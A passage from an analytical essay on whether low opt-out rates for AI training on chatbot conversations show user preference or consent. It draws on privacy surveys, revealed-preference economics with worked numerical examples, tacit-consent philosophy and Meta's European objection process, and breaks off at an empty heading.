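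Five others kept the default. Most gave no reason, but one said they had already removed the important details, so they didn't mind sharing the rest. Another student said at first, "I would opt out of this," then read the description in the pop-up window and decided to leave training on. The researchers had used wording consistent with OpenAI's own description of the setting. The student may have learned that training was less worrying than it sounded, or they may have dropped a reasonable objection because of the company's wording.

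One student who opted out wasn't fully confident that it would work. Another trusted the promise so completely that they stopped disguising personal details.

Ten students are far too few to estimate an opt-out rate, and the panel showed them a warning about sensitive information just before the switch, which probably encouraged them to use it. The data also belonged to invented people. But even computer science students, who should find a settings menu less daunting than most people do, went from no opt-outs to four when the option appeared in front of them. The researchers could therefore infer almost nothing about what the students would choose from their inaction in the first session.

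### Is talk cheap?

Defenders of opt-out rates can reply that people's actions are better evidence than their words. Researchers have long observed that people say they worry about privacy but still share personal information, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. Chatbot users fit this pattern well. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances, and 27% their mental health. Defenders can argue that if these people were as worried as they say, more of them would avoid sharing such details or opt out.

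This is partly right, since the Germans who said no to Meta gave up nothing by saying it. People are often more relaxed about their data when their decisions have consequences. Most were relaxed when shown the neutral cookie banner, and most of the Facebook users who could sell their data named a price. Some of the 66% would probably agree to training in return for a modest benefit.

People who discuss their health with a chatbot want the answer enough to take the risk, but they can still object to training. ChatGPT will answer the same question with training switched off, so it is consistent to share a symptom and object to the company's further use of it. Opting out would test whether people mean what they say, but in the British survey only 14% knew that they could. For the other 86%, not opting out isn't evidence either way.

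People also protect themselves in ways that an opt-out rate doesn't record. About half of the regular users Grosse and Ebert surveyed said they either never entered sensitive information or always edited it first. These self-reports may miss a lot that people reveal without noticing, but they suggest that the gap between what people say and what they do is smaller than the paradox implies.

Another explanation is that people make poor decisions about privacy. Kwesi and colleagues cite research showing that people can't work through every risk and are prone to the same present bias as the employees in the Afghan savings study. If this is right, people's behavior understates how much they would care on reflection. But people who are unsure of the risks could also exaggerate them when an interviewer brings them up, so we can't decide whether to trust survey answers or opt-out rates just from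 knowing that people make mistakes.

Some people have given up on controlling their data. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh, 2025) analyzed about 2.5 million posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from December 2022 to July 2024. Some users adjusted their settings and limited what they shared. Others dismissed the risks or put convenience first, and others felt that companies would get their data whatever they did. Resigned and indifferent users both leave the training setting on, but only the resigned ones would prefer that the company didn't train on their chats. Forum posts can't show how common each attitude is among all users.

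The paradox is a good reason to doubt that people object strongly, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they object at all, at least until they know about the opt-out switch and believe it works.

### Why surveys disagree

Survey results depend on the question, on what people know when they answer it, and on who is asking. The studies in this section differ on all three:

| Study | Who would get the data | What people could answer | Result |
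|---|---|---|---|
| noyb | Meta | Want it, don't want it, don't care | 7% wanted it |
| DuckDuckGo | AI companies in general | Degrees of comfort | 58% uncomfortable |
| Tran and colleagues | Various outside organizations | 0 to 100 for appropriateness | Average of 38 |
| Alzughbi and colleagues | Researchers, sometimes with partners | Take part or not | Yes to 61% of scenarios |
| Wildemann and Ambach | A Swiss open-source project | Donate or decline | 91.7% donated |

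These results come from different countries and concern different data, so averaging them or treating any one as the true level of support would be a mistake. The same person could, without contradiction, refuse to let Meta train on their data, join a university study and donate a chat about a referendum.

Results also depend on which answers a survey offers. The German survey let people say they didn't care, and more than a quarter chose that answer. If it had offered only yes and no, those people would have had to choose one, and the reported share against could have been anywhere from 66% to 93%.

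People seem to become more favorable toward training on their data when told that it makes a chatbot more accurate, and presumably less favorable when told that employees may read their chats. Both statements can be true, so a survey that mentions only one of them isn't neutral. Leaving out both doesn't solve the problem, because many people would then be giving an opinion on something they had never heard of.

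Several of these studies recruited through websites that pay participants, and people who are very protective of their data are less likely to join one. This could make the public look less worried than it is. Asking about "privacy" may have the opposite effect, by reminding people of worries they seldom think about.

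## Can preferences be calculated from choices made under a default?

A company can't calculate what its users want from an opt-out rate alone, because groups with very different preferences can produce the same rate. If it also knew how many people would switch training on under an opt-in design, it could estimate the views of those who would make the same choice under either default. It still wouldn't know what people want if they keep whichever default they get, and they may be the great majority.

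Economists treat this as a question of identification. A quantity is identified if the available data and stated assumptions are enough to determine its value. If they aren't, more data of the same kind doesn't help. A chatbot company with 100 million accounts can know its opt-out rate to several decimal places and still not know whether most of its users object.

### Noticing, objecting and acting

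To opt out, a person has to notice the setting, object to training, and object strongly enough to make the effort. The simplest model assumes that people who object are no more likely to notice the setting than anyone else. Then:

opt-out rate = share who notice × share whose objection outweighs the effort

Suppose 5% of users opt out, 40% notice the setting, and 66% object to training. The 5% is invented, but the other two figures are roughly the shares of Meta's German users who remembered a notification and who didn't want their data used. The share who both notice and object is 0.40 × 0.66, so at most 26.4% of users could opt out. About one in five of these aware objectors therefore acted (5 ÷ 26.4 ≈ 0.19).

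That makes the objectors look rather apathetic, but the result depends heavily on the guess about how many users notice the opt-out. Among British chatbot users, 14% knew they could opt out. If only that share notice, the ceiling falls to 9.2%, and more than half of the objectors who noticed must have acted.

All of these combinations produce the same 5%:

| Notice the setting | Object to training | Aware objectors who act | Opt-out rate |
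|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 5% |

A company that knew only the last column couldn't tell whether a tenth of its users objected or all of them did.

The assumption that noticing is unrelated to attitude is also doubtful, because people who dislike AI training are more likely to read news about it and look for a switch. Without that assumption, if 40% of users notice and 66% object, the group that does both could be anywhere from 6% (40% + 66% − 100%) to 40% of users. If the opt-out rate were 5%, between 12.5% and 83% of that group would have opted out.

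### Ranking options only where choices agree

Economists usually infer what people want from what they choose, which they call revealed preference. If someone takes tea when coffee is available at the same price, they presumably prefer tea. Defaults complicate this method because the same person may keep the training setting they are given, whether it starts on or off.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a cautious way to handle such conflicts. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may change what a person picks but don't matter for judging how good the result is for them. The prominence of a default is one example. Under their rule, option A ranks above option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

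By this rule, someone who would refuse training under either default ranks refusing above allowing, and someone who would allow it under either default ranks allowing above refusing. The rule gives no ranking for someone who would keep whichever setting they started with.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest deciding what counts as an ancillary condition by imagining that someone else chooses for the person. A red car is still red if someone else picks it, but the effort of finding a toggle disappears because it is part of the act of choosing. This supports treating the default as separate from the outcome, which is whether the company trains on the person's chats.

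The rule is attractive because it never treats a person's own choice as a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel also proved that any other rule with this property ranks fewer options than theirs. An analyst who wants more rankings therefore has to use information other than the choices.

One objection to the rule is that it leaves too many options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept that its rankings may be "extremely coarse" when people's choices conflict badly. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, add that researchers usually see each person's choice under only one default, so they can't tell whose choices would have conflicted. They also object that the rule gives no information about the people whose behavior depends on the default. Those are the people a company most needs to know about when it chooses a default.

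Bernheim and Rangel allow one remedy: an analyst can discard a choice if the person misunderstood their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. That choice doesn't show that the visitors wanted to be hit by a car.

A chatbot user who has never heard of the training setting is in a similar position, because they think they have only one option. If we discard their inaction and they later refuse when asked directly, we would rank refusal above permission. But click records don't show who knew about the setting, so a company would need other evidence to decide which choices to discard. Discarding uninformed choices also doesn't help with people who understood the setting and would have kept whichever default they were given.

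It may be right to leave the options unranked for those people, because some users don't have a settled view of AI training and may have no hidden preference to discover. The company still has to choose a default.

### Estimating the views of consistent choosers

Goldin and Reck found a way to learn more about preferences without seeing the same person under both defaults. They compare a group that starts with the option on to a group that starts with it off.

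A person can respond to the two defaults in four ways:

| Type of person | If training starts on | If training starts off |
|---|---|---|
| Always allows it | Leaves it on | Switches it on |
| Always refuses it | Switches it off | Leaves it off |
| Follows the default | Leaves it on | Leaves it off |
| Defies the default | Switches it off | Switches it on |

People who always allow training and people who always refuse it are consistent choosers, since they would pick the same option whichever was the default. To estimate what share of them favor training, Goldin and Reck make four assumptions:

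- The default changes what people choose, but not which outcome they prefer.
- The two groups are comparable, as they would be if the company assigned the defaults at random.
- Consistent choosers prefer the option they choose.
- Nobody defies the default.

Let *Y*₁ be the share who allow training when it starts on, and *Y*₀ the share who allow it when it starts off. When training starts off, the only people who end up with it on are those who always allow it. When it starts on, the only people who end up with it off are those who always refuse. So:

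share who always allow training = *Y*₀

share who always refuse training = 1 − *Y*₁

share who are consistent choosers = *Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁

Dividing the people who always allow training by all the consistent choosers gives the result:

share of consistent choosers who favor training = *Y*₀ ÷ (*Y*₀ + 1 − *Y*₁)

The remaining users, *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, follow the default. In Goldin and Reck's hypothetical example, a company wants to use customers' data for advertising, and 65% of customers allow this under an opt-out default but 40% do under an opt-in default. The consistent choosers are the 40% who would opt in and the 35% who would opt out. Together they make up 75% of customers, and 53% of them are in favor (0.40 ÷ 0.75).

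Now take two invented AI companies, each with an opt-out rate of 5%, so *Y*₁ is 95% at both. They differ in how many people would switch training on if it started off:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out rate when training starts on | 5% | 5% |
| Opt-in rate when training starts off (*Y*₀) | 10% | 2% |
| Consistent choosers | 15% | 7% |
| Consistent choosers who favor training | 67% | 29% |
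| People who follow the default | 85% | 93% |

At Company A, two-thirds of the consistent choosers want training on their data, while at Company B more than two-thirds are against it. Nobody could detect this difference from the companies' opt-out rates.

If more people would switch training on when it is off by default than would switch it off when it is on by default, most consistent choosers favor it. If the two rates are equal, consistent choosers are evenly split. A company that has only used an opt-out design has measured only the opt-out rate. It can't assume that the opt-in rate would be higher just because the opt-out rate is low.

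Small errors in either rate also matter when there are so few consistent choosers. If the opt-out rate is 5%, an opt-in rate of 4% implies that 44% of consistent choosers are in favor, while a rate of 6% implies 55%. A company would need large groups and careful counting to know which side had the majority.

### Where the assumptions could fail

Anthropic used an opt-in design until it changed its terms in 2025, but comparing users' choices before and after the change would not isolate the effect of the default. The company changed the storage period and the visibility of the choice at the same time, and its users before and after may differ.

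Random assignment would solve that problem, but the other assumptions could still fail. People who read the default as advice may feel differently about training depending on whether the setting starts on or off, in which case they have no single preference for the formula to recover.

The assumption about consistent choosers can fail too. Someone who always turns off Gemini's "Keep activity" setting just to hide their chat history would count as a consistent opponent of training even if they had no opinion on it. Someone who always clicks the brightest button to get rid of a notice could count as a consistent supporter. Goldin and Reck say their method removes only mistakes caused by the feature that changed between the groups, so a mistake people make under both defaults will look like a preference.

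People who defy the default distort the estimate less. A few might distrust the company enough to reject whatever setting it chose for them. They would turn training off when it starts on and turn it on when it starts off, so they would add equally to both groups that the formula counts as consistent, pulling the estimate toward 50%. If 1% of Company B's users were like this, 1% of users would really always allow training and 4% would always refuse. The true share in favor would be 20%, not the 29% that the formula gives.

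Defiance can therefore hide the size of a majority among the consistent choosers without reversing it. The problem is more serious for the whole population. Goldin and Reck show that if some people defy the default, a majority could choose the same option under each design even though most people prefer the other.

### What about everyone else?

Even if all four assumptions hold, Company A has learned the preferences of only 15% of its users, and Company B has learned those of only 7%. The remaining users, who follow the default, could all favor training or all oppose it. The share of all users in favor is therefore between *Y*₀ and *Y*₁, which is 10% to 95% at Company A and 2% to 95% at Company B.

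These ranges are so wide that what each company's users want overall depends almost entirely on the default followers, whose choices don't show their preferences. For most of Company A's users to favor training, at least 47% of its default followers would have to favor it. At Company B, the figure is 52%, close to Company A's even though the two companies looked like opposites earlier.

To narrow the range, an analyst has to assume something about the followers. One option is to assume that they share the consistent choosers' views, which would mean that 67% of Company A's users and 29% of Company B's favor training. There is good reason to doubt this assumption, because people are more likely to act when they have more at stake. Someone who likes training gains almost nothing by switching it on, since one person's chats barely improve a model, while someone who objects can keep all of their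 own future chats out. If this makes objectors more likely to act, a larger share of followers than of consistent choosers will favor training.

Goldin and Reck use records of nearly 10,000 employees at the company in Madrian and Shea's pension study to show how much such assumptions matter. Participation was 49.1% when employees had to sign up and 85.9% when the company enrolled them automatically. So 63.2% of employees were consistent choosers, and 77.7% of those wanted the pension.

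The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what one assumes about the other 37%:

| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Followers who want the pension | All employees who want it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 49% to 86% |
| They have the same views as consistent choosers | 78% | 78% |
| They have the same views as consistent choosers of the same pay, age, sex and race | 71% | 75% |
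| Within each such group, only the strength of a preference decides who acts | 56% | 69% |

Adjusting for pay changed the result because pay was linked both to whether employees chose consistently and to whether they wanted the pension. Employees earning more than $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent choosers than those earning less than $20,000. Among consistent choosers, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to want the pension. Well-paid employees were therefore overrepresented among the consistent choosers, whose preferences the formula measures.

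Goldin and Reck also compared their estimates with how long people stayed at the company. Employees kept the employer's contributions only if they stayed for two years, so those who expected to leave sooner had less reason to enroll. The groups that the method classed as keener on the pension did stay longer, which suggests that it was detecting real differences between people and not just noise.

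For pensions, all the plausible assumptions lead to the conclusion that a majority wanted to enroll. An AI company with a 5% opt-out rate probably couldn't rely on different assumptions leading to the same conclusion. In the pension data, barely a third of people followed the default, and the minimum share who wanted to enroll was close to half even with no assumption about what those people wanted. If 85% or 93% of users followed the default, the estimate would depend almost entirely on what was assumed about them. Matching users by age or income wouldn't help much if those who act differ from those who don't mainly in how much they have read about AI.

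A company can learn about some of the people who follow the default by making the choice easier. Goldin and Reck call this kind of change a decision quality instrument, which affects how many people choose consistently but not what they want. Simplifying the opt-out form might qualify.

In their invented example, 40% of customers first allow data use when it is off by default and 65% when it is on. After the change, the figures are 45% and 50%. Consistent choosers have risen from 75% of customers to 95%, so another 20% of customers now choose for themselves. The share who always allow data use has risen by only five points, from 40% to 45%. Of the customers who started choosing consistently:

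5 ÷ 20 = 25% are in favor

The share of consistent choosers in favor also falls, from 53% before the change to 47% afterward (0.45 ÷ 0.95). Looking only at the people who got through the original form would have wrongly suggested that a majority was in favor.

This method works only if simplifying the form doesn't change people's minds. A clearer explanation of training might well change them, as it did for the student who meant to opt out until they read the description of the setting. The method also doesn't show what people want if they still follow the default after the change.

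### Does a two-click switch show that people hardly mind?

Defenders of opt-out rates can argue that training is so easy to switch off that anyone who leaves it on can't mind very much. This is more modest and more persuasive than claiming that inactive users approve of training.

Suppose opting out takes 30 seconds and a user values their time at $20 an hour. The effort costs them about 17 cents. If *v* is what opting out is worth to them and *c* is what it costs:

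the user opts out if *v* > *c*

so for a user who doesn't opt out, *v* ≤ 17 cents

If this is right, it hardly matters that 66% of people say no in a survey, because most of them wouldn't give up 17 cents' worth of time to get what they said they wanted.

This argument works for some users. If a person reads a clear and accurate screen, with equally prominent buttons for yes and no, and leaves training on, they probably don't object strongly. But the argument only concerns how strongly people object, and a person who would pay ten cents to keep their chats out of training is still against it. The same reasoning applies to an opt-in design, where anyone who left training off couldn't want it very much, so the argument gives the company no reason to prefer its own default. Small objections can also add up. If keeping their chats out of training is worth 17 cents to each of 90 million people,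 the total is about $15 million.

A more basic problem is that people who don't know about the switch never compared *v* with *c*, so the 17-cent limit applies only to people who know they have a choice.

Even aware users can weigh the effort of opting out only against the benefit they expect. Goldin and Reck (2018), in their *Online Appendix*, consider people who don't know in advance how much an option matters to them, and who look into it only if they expect the gain to exceed some threshold. Their inaction shows that they expected to gain less than the threshold, but they might actually have gained more. A user might think that only software processes their chats, and value opting out at a few cents. If they learned that employees could read some of those chats, they might value it at $50. Conversely, someone who overestimates the danger and still does nothing has even less at stake than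 they think.

Distrust also raises the limit, though not by much. If a user thinks there is a 50% chance that the company will honor the setting, opting out is worth half as much to them, so not opting out implies that they value keeping their data out of training at no more than 33 cents.

The limit also depends on counting all the time, effort and features a user gives up to opt out. Two clicks may take 30 seconds, but deciding whether to make them can take much longer, and in Gemini the user also loses other features. A company can count the clicks on its own screens, but it can't easily measure how much thought the decision takes.

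Procrastination makes a larger difference. The present-bias model from the Afghan savings study shows how much. Suppose a user gives future costs and benefits 70% of the weight of immediate ones (*β* = 0.7) and always expects to opt out tomorrow. Each day of delay lets the company train on another day of chats, which does the user some harm, *d*, later on. It also lets the user put off the effort, which feels 30% smaller if it comes tomorrow. So they delay whenever:

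*βd* < (1 − *β*)*c*

*d* < (0.3 ÷ 0.7) × 17 cents ≈ 7 cents

This user will put off a 17-cent task indefinitely as long as each day's delay costs less than about 7 cents. Someone who leaves the switch alone for a year could therefore lose as much as $26, about 150 times what using it would have cost.

These numbers are invented, and a real user might eventually notice the pattern and act. But the example shows that "it takes only two clicks" doesn't prove people hardly mind. That conclusion follows only if people also know about the switch, understand what it does, and don't keep putting it off.

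### Why the cause of inertia matters

In *The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401(k) Plans*, Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) list four possible causes of the default effect in pension plans: the time and effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention, and psychological anchoring (judging other options against the default). They built a realistic model of each and worked out which default would be best for employees. The best default, how much employees would gain from it, and how ambiguous their preferences were all depended on the model.

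In the switching-cost example, suppose a million users leave training on but would rather have it off. If the only thing stopping them is 17 cents' worth of effort, the wrong default costs them at most about $170,000 in total. If they are procrastinators like the one described above, it could cost them up to $26 million a year. If they haven't noticed the setting, the cost has no upper limit. The opt-out rate could be the same in all three cases.

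Anchoring is harder to deal with because it can affect the preference itself. If people judge training to be acceptable partly because it was already on, an economist has to decide whether to respect that judgment or the one they would have made under an opt-in design, and more data on choices would not settle the question.

Economists disagree about whether present bias is a mistake or just how some people value the present. Bernheim and Mueller Gastell (2020), in *Optimal Default Options*, report that for the pension models in the 2015 study, the best default was the same either way. An analyst can therefore sometimes recommend a default without settling every question about human psychology, but only after checking that the same default is best under each plausible explanation. For AI training, that check would require estimates of awareness, effort and delay that companies haven't published.

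### Choosing the default that fewest people leave

There is still a respectable case for using opt-out rates to set defaults. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized nudges, proposed choosing the default that the fewest people opt out of. In pension simulations, Bernheim and colleagues found that this rule did little harm even when it didn't pick the best default, and they considered it a reasonable rule of thumb.

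An AI company can't apply the rule using only a low opt-out rate, because the rule compares how many people leave each default. At both Company A and Company B, 5% of people opt out when training is on by default. When training is off by default, 10% opt in at Company A, so the rule favors an opt-out design there. Only 2% opt in at Company B, so the rule favors an opt-in design.

Bernheim and Mueller Gastell found that the rule can go badly wrong when people choose from a continuous range, such as a contribution rate, and greatly exaggerate the effort of switching. If they give that effort more than three times the weight they should, the best default can be the one that *most* people leave, because people are more likely to choose for themselves when the default is unattractive. When there are only a few options, as with a training toggle, the rule still gives approximately the best result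 even if people severely exaggerate the effort.

That result supports using opt-out rates, but it depends on three conditions. Whoever sets the default has to want what the users want. The effort of switching has to be unrelated to which option people prefer, so the rule could fail if, for example, people who object to training were also worse at navigating settings menus. And switching has to be easy enough that nearly everyone who keeps a default prefers it.

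Neither invented company can meet the last condition. At Company A, 85% of people would leave training on if it started on and off if it started off, and they can't prefer both. Whatever they prefer, under at least one of the two defaults, at least 45% of the users who kept the default would have preferred the opposite setting, unless many of them are indifferent. The figure is slightly higher at Company B, where even more people follow the default.

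## Is not objecting a form of consent?

Not objecting can be a form of consent, but only when people know that their silence will count as permission and can easily refuse. Some users who leave AI training switched on meet those conditions, but many don't. EU data protection law doesn't accept silence as consent, but it lets companies use personal data without consent in some circumstances. Meta relies on this to train on Europeans' public posts.

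### Permission and preference

Consent is an act that gives somebody permission. A preference is a state of mind, and people can have either one without the other.

Suppose a man agrees to lend his brother his car to avoid an argument, then spends the week hoping his brother will change his mind. He has consented, though he doesn't want his brother to have the car. Suppose a woman has more apples than she can eat and would love her neighbors to take some, but has never told them. A neighbor who climbs the fence and fills a basket has guessed correctly what she wants, but didn't have her permission.

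A user who clicks "accept" to get rid of a notice about AI training may have given permission for something they dislike. Another user might gladly donate their chats but has never heard of the setting, and so hasn't given permission.

A company could know exactly what its users want and still not have their consent. Saunders (2023), in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent*, imagines a country where 99% of people have signed up as organ donors, and a surgeon who removes a dead patient's organs without checking the register. The surgeon is very probably right that the patient had signed up, but is still guessing. Similarly, a survey in which 99% of users favored training would be excellent evidence of their preferences, but it wouldn't be permission to train on their data, especially not from the 1% who didn't favor it.

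Hurtig separates the two less sharply, defending the view that consent is itself a mental state. On that view, the woman with the apples might have consented all along. This wouldn't help an AI company much, because it would still need to find out which of its silent users were willing.

### When silence counts

Political philosophers have long studied whether not objecting counts as consent, because governments also claim the consent of people who have never expressly given it. In the seventeenth century, John Locke argued that anyone who lives in a country tacitly consents to its government.

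In a 1976 paper, the philosopher A. John Simmons asked what would have to be true for silence to count. His example is a company chairman who announces that the next board meeting will be on Tuesday at 8 a.m. instead of the usual Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" If the directors stay silent, they have agreed to come. The online summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* lists his five conditions:

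- The situation clearly calls for consent, and the person knows this.
- The person has a reasonable period in which to object, and knows how.
- The person knows when that period ends.
- Objecting is reasonably easy.
- Objecting doesn't have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

A board whose members had to cut off an arm to object would fail the last two.

Consent doesn't require approval. A director who hates early mornings but stays silent to avoid being the only one to complain has still consented. Edward points out in *Unintentional Consent* that if consent required approval, people could escape almost any agreement by saying they had never inwardly liked it. Simmons (1998) adds in the encyclopedia entry *Consent* that consent must be voluntary, which excludes consent obtained through coercion or an unfair bargaining advantage.

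Under these conditions, a user who reads a clear notice, knows the deadline, means to object, and never gets around to it has tacitly consented to training. A company could fairly say that this user gave permission, but not that they wanted the training.

### Hume's ship

David Hume attacked Locke's argument in his 1748 essay "Of the Original Contract". He argued that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from one day's wages to the next can't freely choose to leave the country, so staying doesn't show consent. Hume compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying aboard when his only alternative is to jump into the sea. Simmons also concluded that few citizens, if any, had tacitly consented to their government.

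For AI training, Hume's objection matters most when people can refuse only by leaving. American users of Meta's services had no clear way to opt out. Someone who objected could stop posting publicly or close their account, but they might then lose contact with relatives or customers. That loss is much less serious than drowning, as in Hume's example, but it still makes staying weak evidence of consent.

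A training toggle largely avoids this problem. ChatGPT users can switch training off and keep using the product as before, so those who know about the switch give up very little by refusing.

### The director who wasn't listening

Edward changes the boardroom example so that one director daydreams through the announcement, says nothing, and later learns that everyone expects them on Tuesday. Simmons thought it absurd that anyone could consent unintentionally, but Edward argues that this director did, because the chairman spoke clearly and the director could have listened and is responsible for not listening.

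This argument works well for companies whose users ignore their notices. If someone deleted a clear email about AI training without reading it, perhaps they should bear the consequences.

Whether not objecting is a form of consent depends on how much attention we can reasonably expect from people. A director has a duty to listen in board meetings, and the chairman can see who is in the room. Facebook users have no duty to read every message from Facebook, and a company that sends its users many trivial notifications is partly to blame when they miss an important one.

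Edward also suggests that people could agree in advance to let their silence count, for example by joining a board that has this rule. A company could put the same rule in its terms of service. But users would have to really agree to the rule first, and a user who skipped the terms and later missed the notice didn't knowingly agree to the rule or to the training.

Other philosophers would say the daydreamer didn't consent. According to *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent*, Raz held that staying silent is consent only if the person believes it will change what somebody else may or must do. Even if Edward is right, we can't learn what someone wants from consent they didn't know they were giving.

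### Organ donation without presuming consent

The most developed argument for treating a failure to opt out as consent concerns organ donation. People often call opt-out donation "presumed consent", on the theory that anyone who hasn't objected would probably agree. Saunders (2012), in *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions*, defends opt-out donation but rejects that theory, arguing that consent is an act a person either has or hasn't performed, so presuming it can't create it.

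Saunders argues that not registering an objection can itself be the act of consenting. No gesture is naturally a sign of consent, so a state could decide that people consent by carrying a card, signing a register, or staying off a list of objectors. In *Understanding (and) consent* (2016), he stresses that this works only under certain background conditions, mainly widespread public knowledge of the system.

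De Wispelaere (2011), in *Tacitly opting out of organ donation*, objected that this makes the act enough for consent, whatever the person's attitude. One could instead require a consent procedure to match what people want at least roughly, say in more than half of cases. Saunders replied that this requirement isn't obviously necessary, and that opt-out systems can meet it anyway.

If De Wispelaere is right, a company that treated silence as consent would also need evidence that most silent users were willing. Its opt-out rate couldn't provide that evidence, because users who follow whichever default they get could hold almost any mix of views.

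MacKay (2015) goes further in *Opt-out and consent*, arguing that opt-out donation doesn't secure people's actual consent. MacKay accepts that people can consent implicitly but, as Saunders describes it, only if they understand what they are doing. Saunders holds that people can consent without that understanding, and also questions whether consent needs it to be valid.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* proposes a minimal version of such a condition, in which people must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to. A chatbot user would need to know that leaving the switch on gives the company permission to train on their chats, and that they can turn it off, but not how a language model works.

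Many users don't meet even this minimal standard. In the 2024 British survey, only 14% of regular chatbot users knew they could opt out. By that standard, most of the others could not have validly consented by staying silent, even if they would have been happy to consent.

### Would a letter to everyone solve the problem?

Saunders's 2023 paper compares opt-out donation with mandated choice, a legally required form of active choice. Supporters of mandated choice complain that people in opt-out systems may not know what they are agreeing to. Saunders replies that the comparison is unfair, because these supporters assume a large public education campaign for their own system and none for opt-out.

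Saunders imagines a government that sends every citizen a form and information about organ donation. Under mandated choice, everyone must return the form. Under an opt-out system, only people who object need to return it, which takes them no more effort than under mandated choice. He argues that if the letter informs people well enough to make one system fair, it informs them well enough for the other.

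He also points out that an active answer can be uninformed. People who have to tick a box may tick any box, as they do with cookie notices and software licenses.

This is a strong reply to the complaint about information. An opt-out design with a clear, unmissable notice can produce better-informed consent than an active choice that people rush through. Saunders's reply to critics who say that silence is a poor guide to what people really want is less convincing. He argues that mandated choice needs the same awareness, but lack of awareness isn't the only thing that stops people from acting.

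In the Afghan savings study, hardly anyone with a default contribution of zero and no matching contributions signed up, even after training, but a third said yes when they had to answer. Even when people have the same information, their silence and their answers aren't necessarily equally good evidence of what they want, though both can count as consent.

The moral case for opt-out donation is also harder to apply to AI companies. Saunders notes that somebody has to do something with a dead body, whereas a company can easily leave a user's chats out of training. The company can also ask its users for consent the next time they log in, which isn't possible with dead patients. MacKay allows that other considerations may outweigh the lack of consent to donation. Saving lives is an obvious candidate, but making a chatbot slightly better is a much weaker reason to proceed without consent.

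In *Normative consent and opt-out organ donation*, Saunders (2010) had earlier offered a different defense, which doesn't require anyone's actual consent. It borrows an idea from the philosopher David Estlund. Roughly, if it would be wrong for someone to refuse, their failure to consent doesn't protect them from what they should have agreed to. This argument has some force when a stranger will die without a kidney, but few people would say that a Facebook user does wrong by keeping their holiday photos out of a language model's training data.

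### Meta's notices and objection form

Meta's European rollout is a useful test because regulators examined the opt-out before training began. The Data Protection Commission, the Irish regulator that supervises Meta for the EU, says in its *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) that Meta told it in March 2024 about a plan to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The commission raised concerns, and Meta paused the plan that June. Meta then revised the plan and set a start date of May 27, 2025.

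By then, Meta had notified users in both 2024 and 2025, simplified the objection form and made it work inside its apps. The form had been available for over a year. This is how the arrangements compare with Simmons's conditions:

| Condition | What Meta did | Was it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| People know the situation calls for consent | Sent notices to all users | Doubtful, because Meta didn't ask for consent |
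| They have time and know how to object | Linked to the form and extended the notice period | Yes, for people who read a notice |
| They know when the period ends | Announced a start date | Partly, because objections still worked afterward but did less |
| Objecting is easy | Required no reasons | Yes, for a user's own posts |
| Objecting isn't very harmful | Let objectors keep their accounts and use Meta AI | Yes |

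For users who read the notice, this opt-out was fairly easy to use. Datenschutz Hamburg, the city's data protection authority, explains in *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) that the form asked for reasons but users could leave that box empty. One objection covered all of a person's linked accounts.

The case for treating silence as consent was weakest on awareness. Only about four in ten users in noyb's German survey remembered a notice. Many of the rest either weren't paying attention when it arrived or never received it in a form they would see.

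Meta also wasn't asking for consent, because its legal position was that it didn't need it, and better notices wouldn't have changed that. A careful reader of the notices would have learned that training would go ahead unless they objected, but not that Meta would treat their silence as permission. Simmons's chairman asks the directors to agree to something, while Meta was closer to a chairman who says he has the power to move the meeting without their agreement but will excuse anyone who complains.

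### A deadline that was and wasn't real

The Norwegian Consumer Council (2025) accused Meta of illegally limiting the right to object by setting a deadline of May 27. Under EU law, people can object at any time, and the Hamburg authority confirmed that they could still do so after training had started.

Users could object at any time, but for posts they had already published, an objection was most effective before May 27. The authority explains that once Meta has trained a model on someone's posts, it can't remove their influence with current technology. An objection filed in June would keep the posts out of future training but wouldn't change a model Meta had already trained on them.

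Late objections are hard to interpret. If few users object in May and more object in June, the later objectors may have consented at first and then changed their minds, or they may have heard about the training only when it appeared in the news.

The harder a decision is to undo, the more reason there also is to make sure that people have understood before going ahead on the basis of their silence. If a director misses the chairman's question about moving a meeting, the board can move it again.

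### Posts by other people

A user's objection doesn't cover pictures of them or posts about them on someone else's account. Whether Meta trains on a group photo therefore depends on the person who posted it, and the others in it can only ask that person to object or delete it.

Goodwin's *Training of Meta's AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes a separate opt-out form for people without accounts and for content that others have shared about them. The Norwegian Consumer Council therefore seems to overstate the problem when it complains that people without accounts couldn't opt out at all. However, the Hamburg authority warns that this form asks for more detailed information and supporting documents. It is also harder to find out that the form exists if you don't use the service that links to it.

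By Simmons's conditions, someone who appears in a stranger's photo has not consented to anything, since they may not know the photo exists. Private messaging raises a similar problem because a conversation belongs to several people. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI assistants in encrypted apps should generally be off unless users opt in, and lists group consent among the difficulties of doing this properly.

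In May 2025, the Hamburg authority reported that Meta also trained on users' conversations with Meta AI, and that users had no option to object to this. A person could fill out the objection form, receive a confirmation, and still have Meta train on those chats.

### Meta's case and its critics

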